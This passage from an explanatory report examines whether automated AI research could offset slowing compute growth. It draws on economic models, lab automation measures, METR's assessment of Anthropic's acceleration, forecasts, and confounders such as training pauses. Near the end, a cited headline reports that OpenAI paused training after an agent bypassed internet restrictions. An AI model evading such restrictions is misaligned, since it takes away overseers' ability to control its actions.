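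The first estimate would allow an explosion and the second would almost rule it out. Neither is very reliable. Both come from only 27 yearly observations, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much for research as for training. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, an assumption they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate drops to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute another way.

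A σ just below 1 would matter less in practice than the formal condition suggests. With equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour can increase research effort by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This factor is 2 if σ is 0.5, 16 if it is 0.8, and 512 if it is 0.9, so at 0.9 software could improve enormously before compute became the limit.

One way around the limit is to run smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run more of them on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, better algorithms don't help in this way, because they raise the level of the leading AI models just as fast, and researchers then need to test their ideas at that higher level. Smaller experiments bring only a one-time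 gain in that model, unless AI keeps getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

Automated researchers could also get more out of each experiment. Eth and Davidson suggest that these systems would find bugs before starting, choose the most promising tests, stop each test as soon as the answer was clear and analyse every result in depth. They could also concentrate on methods that need little computing, such as better prompts or better software around a finished model. These improvements are plausible, but nobody has shown that they could make up for ideas getting harder to find.

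In the AI Futures model, released in late 2025 by the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, automated programmers can speed up research only to a certain point if compute for experiments is fixed. But AI can also improve at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, which multiplies the value of each experiment. Progress can then keep accelerating on fixed compute if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

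Training compute could also be a limit. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable algorithms help mainly in large training runs. If that remains true, automated researchers could discover better algorithms that no laboratory has enough compute to use. But past researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected ever larger runs. If compute had been fixed, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

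A new model can also take months to train before it can contribute to research. Eth and Davidson answer that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten their training runs. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still give the model ten times as much effective compute. They expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

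### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how useful AI must be to its own developers for progress to accelerate without more compute or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product exceeds 1:

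1. **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithms divided by the growth rate of research effort, including both staff and compute. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
2. **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** A 1% gain in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points. A tenfold gain raises it by about 15.
3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI improves by one point. Hardly any direct evidence exists, so they work out how large it would have to be.

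With the first two values, each one-point improvement in AI must raise research productivity by at least 15%. The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have required about a tenfold gain.

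This conclusion depends on uncertain figures. Some estimates that include every stage of training have algorithms improving tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a return of 9% would exceed it. But Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean a return of only 2% to 4% per point.

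Some of the gain also comes from running more AI rather than better AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. The condition holds compute fixed, so gains from running more AI shouldn't count toward it.

These corrections make it more likely that the feedback is still too weak, but it seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their 9% is an average over about a year and a half, so the latest models may already be worth more per point.

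The calculation also leaves out a second loop, in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips. This loop could sustain acceleration even if software alone couldn't. But it is slower and depends on the same power, chips and budgets that analysts expect to limit growth around 2030.

### Between explosion and slowdown

Automated researchers could make up for slower growth in inputs without setting off an explosion. Suppose compute for experiments and compute for running automated researchers both grow by a factor of 1.4 a year. If αλ is less than β, algorithmic progress settles at a steady rate of λ/(β−αλ) times the growth rate of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the researchers are human and their number also grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, the multiplier is only λ/β. The table again uses the illustrative values α = 2/3 and λ = 0.75.

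| β | Algorithms per year, human researchers | Algorithms per year, AI researchers | Effective compute per year, AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3× | 1.9× | 2.6× |
| 0.7 | 1.4× | 3.5× | 4.9× |
| 0.62 | 1.5× | 8.2× | 11.5× |
| 0.5 | 1.7× | keeps accelerating | keeps accelerating |

At β = 0.7, automation keeps algorithms improving slightly faster than they do today, but effective compute grows only 4.9 times a year, compared with 12 times today, because training runs grow more slowly. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two-thirds of today's pace. At β = 0.62, automation makes up for nearly all of the lost growth.

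The outcome therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well. Lowering β from 0.9 to 0.5 turns a severe slowdown into an explosion, and the published estimates of r are too uncertain to rule out either. It would take a coincidence for today's pace to continue exactly, but not for it to slow or quicken moderately.

The table assumes that AI does all the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research could go at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in a model where better technology both makes AI labour cheaper and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the model, cheaper labour alone has limited value because the tasks are complements. The model deliberately leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether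 those limits would stop an intelligence explosion.

AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts" that end when the other kinds become the bottleneck. For example, if software already runs at 50% of a chip's top speed, perfect optimisation can only double its speed. In a METR experiment, an AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. It found cheap improvements at first, but its gains levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. The gains from paying human researchers diminished much more slowly. The agent's result comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence of what the best agents can do.

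A spurt of AI progress could also be limited to work that a program can check. Progress would then accelerate by the measures that laboratories use for their own research, but its effect on the rest of the economy would grow far more slowly.

Algorithmic progress would take several years to settle at the steady rates in the table. If automation began with algorithms doubling every three months, then even at β = 0.9 they would improve faster than today for more than two years. After that, they would improve more slowly than today, with the rate falling towards 1.9 times a year.

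## How much of AI research is automated in 2026

No laboratory has fully automated its research. At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI agents now do much of the daily work, but people choose the questions and supervise the results. Progress at Anthropic also seems to have sped up, though the amount is disputed.

### The share of the work that AI does

The most direct measurement is the "R&D Automation Index", which Anthropic introduced in its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates the company's research and development work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

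In August 2026, AI led 26% of Anthropic's work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so AI collaborated on roughly another two-thirds (AL3). None of the work was at AL5.

Anthropic took the data from internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of letting AI judge work that AI produced, and that laboratories have no standard method for this. The jump since February is too large to be only a rating error, but the 26% figure could be quite inaccurate.

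OpenAI uses different measures. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Until June, that ratio had been below one.

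The median OpenAI researcher now uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. An agent can run all day and produce nothing useful, so these figures reflect how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out.

OpenAI therefore also had an AI classifier check whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a human had stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning. Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), where he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

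### Where people are still needed

AI is much better at reproducing published research than at doing new research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Agents did worse at original research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis and colleagues (2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two machine-learning papers that were not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they fit OpenAI's finding that agents can carry out research tasks but still need people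 to steer them.

Models' judgement may be improving too. Anthropic compared the next step researchers chose with the step a model would have taken. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. But choosing one good step is easier than choosing a research programme, because a researcher has already set the goal.

### Why more automation need not mean much faster progress

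If AI makes half of the work ten times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of what it was. The whole speeds up about 1.8 times. Even if AI did its half instantly, the whole would only be twice as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on tasks that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster AI makes those tasks.

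| Share of work AI speeds up | Overall, if that share is 10 times faster | Overall, if that share is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3× | 1.35× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 100× |

Most of the gain in research speed comes when little work is left for people to do. Going from 90% to 99% automation could speed up a laboratory's research enormously, whereas going from 26% to 50% could leave its pace almost unchanged.

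Anthropic's index is therefore consistent with a moderate speed-up. Suppose the shares in the index are also shares of working time. If the 26% Claude leads became ten times faster, the 64% on which it collaborates became 1.4 times faster, and the remaining 10% stayed the same, research would be about 1.7 times as fast. Slightly more than half the time saved would come from the work Claude leads.

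Claude produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reports that engineers now produce eight times as much code as before, but that their real productivity gain is unclear.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what this means for research. Readers of Kwa's essay discussed a simple case in which coding takes half of an engineer's time and every piece of code needs the same amount of other work as before. If coding became instant, the engineer could spend all day on the other work and produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase means the extra code needs less other work per line, perhaps because it is less valuable. For example, engineers may test many more ideas because testing takes less effort, but find good ones about as often as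 they used to.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster coding doesn't supply. OpenAI reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but its available compute had also grown a lot. More agents, more chips, or both could have caused the increase.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

Shares of work are a poor measure of pace, so METR assessed the pace directly. Its October assessment took eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with staff. It produced the estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be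 surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic's own estimates have been lower. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, but it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

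In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. It estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the estimate was 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

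METR and the Opus 5.5 system card may be consistent with each other. The 1.9 figure covers acceleration from every cause, and METR attributes only about 80% of it to AI. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, it would have raised the pace to less than 1.45 times the old one.

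The gap matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

A rough calculation shows how much AI would have to contribute to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. Suppose benchmark scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that Anthropic's training compute has kept growing 4-fold a year while its algorithms used to improve 3-fold a year. All of the acceleration must then come from algorithms, which would have to improve about 28-fold a year, three times the old pace on a logarithmic scale.

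If the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour, as in the illustrative values for the feedback loop, this takes about nine times the labour. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes models from other developers, it takes only 3.6 times the labour.

Anthropic's employees report gains that large. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain reported a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its framing and its coarse questions.

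Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be far too small to explain the acceleration. Either Anthropic's researchers gain much more from AI than those workers, or the acceleration has other causes, such as more experiments, or it is smaller than the benchmarks suggest.

The benchmarks could mislead in either direction. METR gives two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Progress in the years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The tests also measure tasks whose results are easy to check.

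Outsiders can't determine how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research without the evidence that the company removed from METR's report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that AI speeds up research but says the exact amount is hard to determine. He promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

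The evidence is better on how AI contributes. According to METR, AI mostly assists people and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

### Forecasts of automated research

Several forecasts put automated research before 2030. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI is aiming for an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In a 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

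| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, from Anthropic's data | AI leads research, then almost fully automates it | mid-2027, then end of 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | automated coder | mid-2028 (median) |
| Wiblin | full automation of AI research begins to look plausible | 2029 or 2030 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 50% success on month-long tasks, if compute growth slows | 2033 |
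| Todd's medium scenario (30% chance) | AI with transformative effects | 2030 to 2035 |

The first three dates come before growth in compute is likely to slow much, even if the slowdown begins in 2028. Wiblin's date falls in the middle of the period when the slowdown is expected. In the last two forecasts, the slowdown comes first and delays AI.

Those early dates refer to different kinds of milestones. Kokotajlo's covers only programming, while OpenAI's is a company goal, and OpenAI itself will judge whether it has been met. By its own measurements, OpenAI met its previous target on time, eleven months after announcing both targets.

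Extrapolating Anthropic's index is especially uncertain. The index rose from 1% in February to 26% in August. A straight line through those points reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve, the usual shape when a new technology replaces an old one, reaches 90% by about February 2027. Even 100% would show only that AI led every task under supervision, not that it could work without supervision.

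Recent surprises have mostly supported the earlier dates. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months, but its view of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

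Others doubt that the acceleration will go very far. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* calls it "very unlikely" that AI could take progress from 2 to 100 times its normal speed within a few years, since that figure has to include the time for training and experiments. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggests only that, if recent trends hold, AI may match human researchers on challenging months-long projects in under a decade, which could be before or after 2030.

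## What would show which outcome has come about

The analyses agree that spending on compute can't keep multiplying for much longer. Their dates for the slowdown range from 2027 to after 2030, and they disagree about which limit will come first. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, for example, Edelman and Ho expected investors to wait for results before each larger investment, while Epoch AI's study of physical limits found that electricity was the tightest constraint. Few of these authors say what would prove them wrong, so the last column of the table is an interpretation of their claims.

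| Analysis | What runs out | When growth slows | Growth afterwards | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI on run length | Useful training time | 2027 or 2029 | Training compute 3.2× a year | Leading runs keep getting longer, well past a year |
| Villalobos and colleagues | Human-written text | About 2028 | Web text 3% a year | Datasets of new human text still grow 2.4× a year after 2032 |
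| Nesov | Money, then text | After 2028 | Compute 1.4× to 1.55× a year | One company buys a $770 billion system in 2030 |
| Edelman and Ho | Investors' willingness to commit early | Gradually, before 2030 | Value of a laboratory's compute about 1.5× a year | A laboratory has a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 |
| Josh You | Chips that other companies now use | Within a few years | The world's rate, recently 2.5× a year | OpenAI and Anthropic still quadruple their compute in 2030 |
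| Todd | Chips and electricity, then researchers | 2028–2032 | Compute about 1.5× a year | Compute and staff keep multiplying after 2032 |
| Epoch AI on physical limits | Power, then chips | After 2030 | No estimate | Shortages keep the largest run far below 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth in OpenAI's budget | After 2028 | Depends on the budget | Time horizons keep their pace for years after compute slows |

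Several of these forecasts share an exception. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov expects funding to fall behind only if AI hasn't become a "transformative commercial success" by about 2029. Another forecaster, You, also thinks compute can't keep growing at this pace unless the world changes fundamentally. Budgets that still tripled every year after 2032 would refute these forecasts only if the rest of the economy looked ordinary.

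The estimates of later growth are closer together than the dates. Todd's is based on ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. 80,000 Hours reports that ASML might be able to support growth in world chip production of only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, compute would grow by a factor of 1.56 a year. In the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov reached nearly the same number by letting budgets grow by 10% a year on top of his original factor of 1.4. He was replying to a reader who had already proposed 1.56, so the two figures aren't independent. Another reader thought even 1.4 might be too high, because chip sales pay for the research that makes chips better.

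Money looks less likely to be the first limit than it did in 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing probably won't be the immediate obstacle. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

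If chips are the first limit, the date depends heavily on how much of the most advanced chip production AI already uses. 80,000 Hours puts the share at around half, while Epoch AI estimated about 12% of advanced logic production for 2025. They are probably counting different sets of factories. If AI's demand for wafers kept growing 1.7 times a year, AI would use all of that production in 2028 under the higher estimate, about two years sooner than under the lower one.

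### What to measure

A test needs thresholds as well as measures. One reasonable threshold for a slowdown is growth that stays below half its recent pace, on a logarithmic scale, for two years.

| Measure | Recent pace | Half that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of leading laboratories | 4× a year | 2× a year |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide | 2.5× a year | 1.6× a year |
| Time horizon | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 8 months |
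| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | 7 points a year |

Data covering less than two years could mislead, since chip sales can dip between product generations. Estimates of a laboratory's compute are also rough. Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind could have had from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a difference equal to about eight months of growth if compute quadruples each year. Spending is easier to follow. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending quadruples each year and OpenAI's triples. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

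Laboratory compute needs to be read alongside world chip output, because a laboratory can offset a slowdown in chip production for a few years by taking chips from other users. Neither measure captures gains from better software for running models, and these gains can be large. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

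Progress depends more on how fast time horizons grow than on their starting level. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extrapolated from OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model with a time horizon of 39 minutes. If time horizons doubled every 218 days, models would be able to complete month-long tasks 4.8 years after o1. If they doubled every four months, that would take 2.7 years. If o1's time horizon were really half or twice the estimate, either date would shift by only one doubling time.

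The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a more exact prediction. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, then twelvefold growth each year should add 16, close to the observed 14. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year while algorithms still improved threefold, the index would rise by about 10 points a year. If algorithmic improvement also slowed to 1.5-fold, it would rise by only 5. A sustained rise of less than 7 points a year would suggest that algorithmic progress had slowed too.

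Automation has to be measured separately from the speed of progress, because growing inputs alone can make progress fast. One candidate is the ratio that Cunningham and colleagues use for the return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast compute and human staff grow. That ratio is now about 1. If compute and staff each grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year and AI made up for all the missing growth, algorithms would have to improve by a factor of 8 a year, and the ratio would be about 5.

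The ratio would also rise for a while without any automation, because progress responds to its inputs with a delay. If algorithms still improved threefold a year after input growth had slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the ratio would be 2.7. Only a ratio that stayed high for several years would point to automation. Outsiders can't calculate the ratio, because laboratories don't publish how many researchers they have or how much compute they use for experiments. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest anyone has come to calculating it.

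### The four combinations

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. What each outcome would mean depends on the training inputs.

| | Progress continues or speeds up | Progress slows |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs keep multiplying** | The test hasn't started | More compute brings smaller gains |
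| **Inputs slow** | Automation outcome, unless a new method explains it | Slow-growth outcome |

If inputs and progress were both still growing fast well after 2032, AI would have to be earning enough to pay for the inputs. Todd notes that if AI revenue kept growing at least threefold a year, it would reach roughly $10 trillion around 2030. He thinks systems earning that much would probably be close to AGI. Continued growth in inputs would then be evidence that AI was replacing a lot of paid work, though not necessarily research.

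If progress slowed while inputs kept growing fast, that would support Ord, who expects poor returns to compute from 2027. Input growth would probably then slow too, because customers and investors would have less reason to pay for larger systems.

If growth in inputs slowed and progress still hadn't slowed after the expected delay, automation would be the leading explanation. Laboratory records showing that AI chose the research questions and ran the experiments would strengthen the case.

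If training inputs grew slowly and AI progress was also slow, that would be the slow-growth outcome, but it wouldn't prove that people were still doing the research. AI could have taken over all of it and still be unable to keep up the pace of progress, because ideas get harder to find and experiments need chips.

### How far each observation should move the odds

Suppose someone starts with 50:50 odds on whether AI will be able to replace the missing inputs when input growth slows. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after an observation equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the observation if AI can replace the inputs, divided by its probability if AI can't.

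Steady progress over the next two years, while inputs keep multiplying, would be only weak evidence that automation is coming rather than a slowdown. Someone who expects automation might give such progress a 90% chance, leaving 10% for pauses and other disruptions. Someone who expects a slowdown might give it 80%, because the slowdown isn't due yet. The ratio of the two is 1.125, so seeing steady progress would raise the chance of automation from 50% to 53%.

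The table applies the same calculation to other observations, each time starting from 50%. The likelihoods are illustrative.

| Observation | Likelihood if AI can replace inputs | Likelihood if it can't | Chance of automation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress while inputs grow fast | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| A year of faster progress that compute and staff don't explain | 50% | 20% | 71% |
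| Steady progress one year after inputs slow | 85% | 60% | 59% |
| Steady progress three years after inputs slow | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| Slower progress three years after inputs slow | 30% | 90% | 25% |

Four periods of steady progress would raise the chance to only 62%, even if we treated them as independent evidence, and they would largely share one cause, the growth in inputs. Todd's own forecast can change by more than that increase from one day to the next.

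The result for three years after the slowdown depends on how often a new method could sustain progress without automation. If the 10% in that row were 35%, the chance of automation would rise only to 67%.

Some useful evidence could arrive before inputs slow. In a 2025 paper, METR expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. According to 80,000 Hours, leading models had passed 16 hours at 50% reliability by September 2026. If that figure doubled every four months, it would pass 100 hours within another year. If people still led nearly all AI research by then, that would count against the automation outcome, even if every trend had continued.

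### What could spoil the test

A long, deliberate pause in training would look like poor returns to compute, because progress would slow while companies went on buying chips. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks, which is too short to affect a yearly growth rate, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*). In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress and for global cooperation.

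After a pause ends, an observer who saw only capability scores might make the opposite mistake and attribute faster progress to a sudden success of automated research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models an agreement between two countries to stop improving their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. If compute doubles every six months, each country has 16 times as much after two years. The pace of progress in the model rises with the square root of research compute, so progress would restart at four times its old speed.

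Gan also finds that growing compute makes such a pause harder to maintain. At the start, a country that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but after two years it would need fewer than six. In his main example, the agreement stops being sustainable after about 19 months, or after 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't estimates for real countries.

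A war over Taiwan would cut the inputs directly. 80,000 Hours cites a February 2025 forecast from the forecasting site Metaculus that gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. It expects that an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of AI chips. Laboratories could still use the chips they had, new American factories might restore some supply within a couple of years, and governments might spend more on AI. The pace of progress after an invasion would be unusually good evidence of how much progress depends on compute, because disappointing models wouldn't have caused the shortage. It would reveal little about whether AI would otherwise have automated research by 2030.

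A recession would be harder to separate from AI itself, since disappointing AI revenue could cause one. If AI revenue was still rising when budgets fell, AI probably didn't cause the recession. Either way, the effects could last a long time. Nesov estimates that the largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and that 25 years later the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, which is growth of about 5% a year. He expects a painful crash in the early 2030s if AI hasn't had a transformative advance by then, followed by faster growth from a lower base.

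A new training method could keep progress going without automated research. Todd expects at least one new driver of progress by 2030, perhaps a way for models to learn from less data or to keep learning after training. A single method should give a burst of progress that fades as its easy gains run out, while automated research should keep producing new methods. Telling the two apart might take several years.

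Saturated benchmarks can make progress appear to slow when it hasn't, because a model that already scores nearly 100% has little room to improve. Models saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier just over a year after its release. Epoch AI has since turned to a set of 50 unsolved research problems, of which AI had solved six by September 2026. Such problems are harder to exhaust, but nobody knows how long they would take a person, so they can't be used to measure a model's time horizon. Revenue has no such ceiling and is hard to fake, but it also depends on prices and how quickly companies adopt AI.

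### Airliners, Moon landings and forecasts from a boom

Forecasts that extrapolate the progress of their era's leading technology have failed before, and a slowdown would be another such failure. The Douglas DC-3 airliner of 1936 cruised at about 330 km/h, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900 km/h. Airliners still cruise at about 900 km/h today, whereas continued growth at that rate would have brought them to around 19,000 km/h.

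The limit on airliner speed was mainly economic. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so faster aircraft burn much more fuel per passenger. Concorde carried passengers at more than 2,100 km/h from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service.

Spaceflight lost much of its funding. NASA's share of US federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966 and had fallen to about 1% by 1975. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has since. In 1969, a government task group outlined plans to land people on Mars in the 1980s. Pan Am had a waiting list for flights to the Moon that eventually reached about 93,000 names.

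An AI slowdown around 2030 would count against forecasts that extrapolated the growth in time horizons without considering the inputs behind it. It would count less against Todd's forecast, which makes fast progress conditional on growing inputs or automation.

However, aviation and spaceflight are hand-picked examples. The number of transistors on a chip, by contrast, doubled about every two years for roughly half a century, despite repeated predictions that this would end. Aircraft and rockets also could not do the research for their successors, so they show only how a boom can end when a technology cannot help improve itself.

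The technologies continued to change the world after those booms ended. Airlines carried about 300 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, at the same cruising speed. Orbital launches fell from about 140 in 1967 to about 55 in 2004, then rose to about 260 in 2024, largely because reusable rockets had made them cheaper.

AI would also keep improving during a slowdown. Laboratories could still train new models with the compute they had, so You sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. If compute and algorithms each improved only 1.5 times a year, effective compute would still grow about ten-million-fold in twenty years. At today's pace, that would take six and a half years. Even if algorithms stopped improving, the twenty-year increase would be more than 3,000-fold. Todd thinks most of the obstacles can eventually be overcome, though they could delay AGI until the late 2030s.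 A slowdown would show that the compute and methods available by about 2030 weren't enough to automate research, but not how much more was needed.
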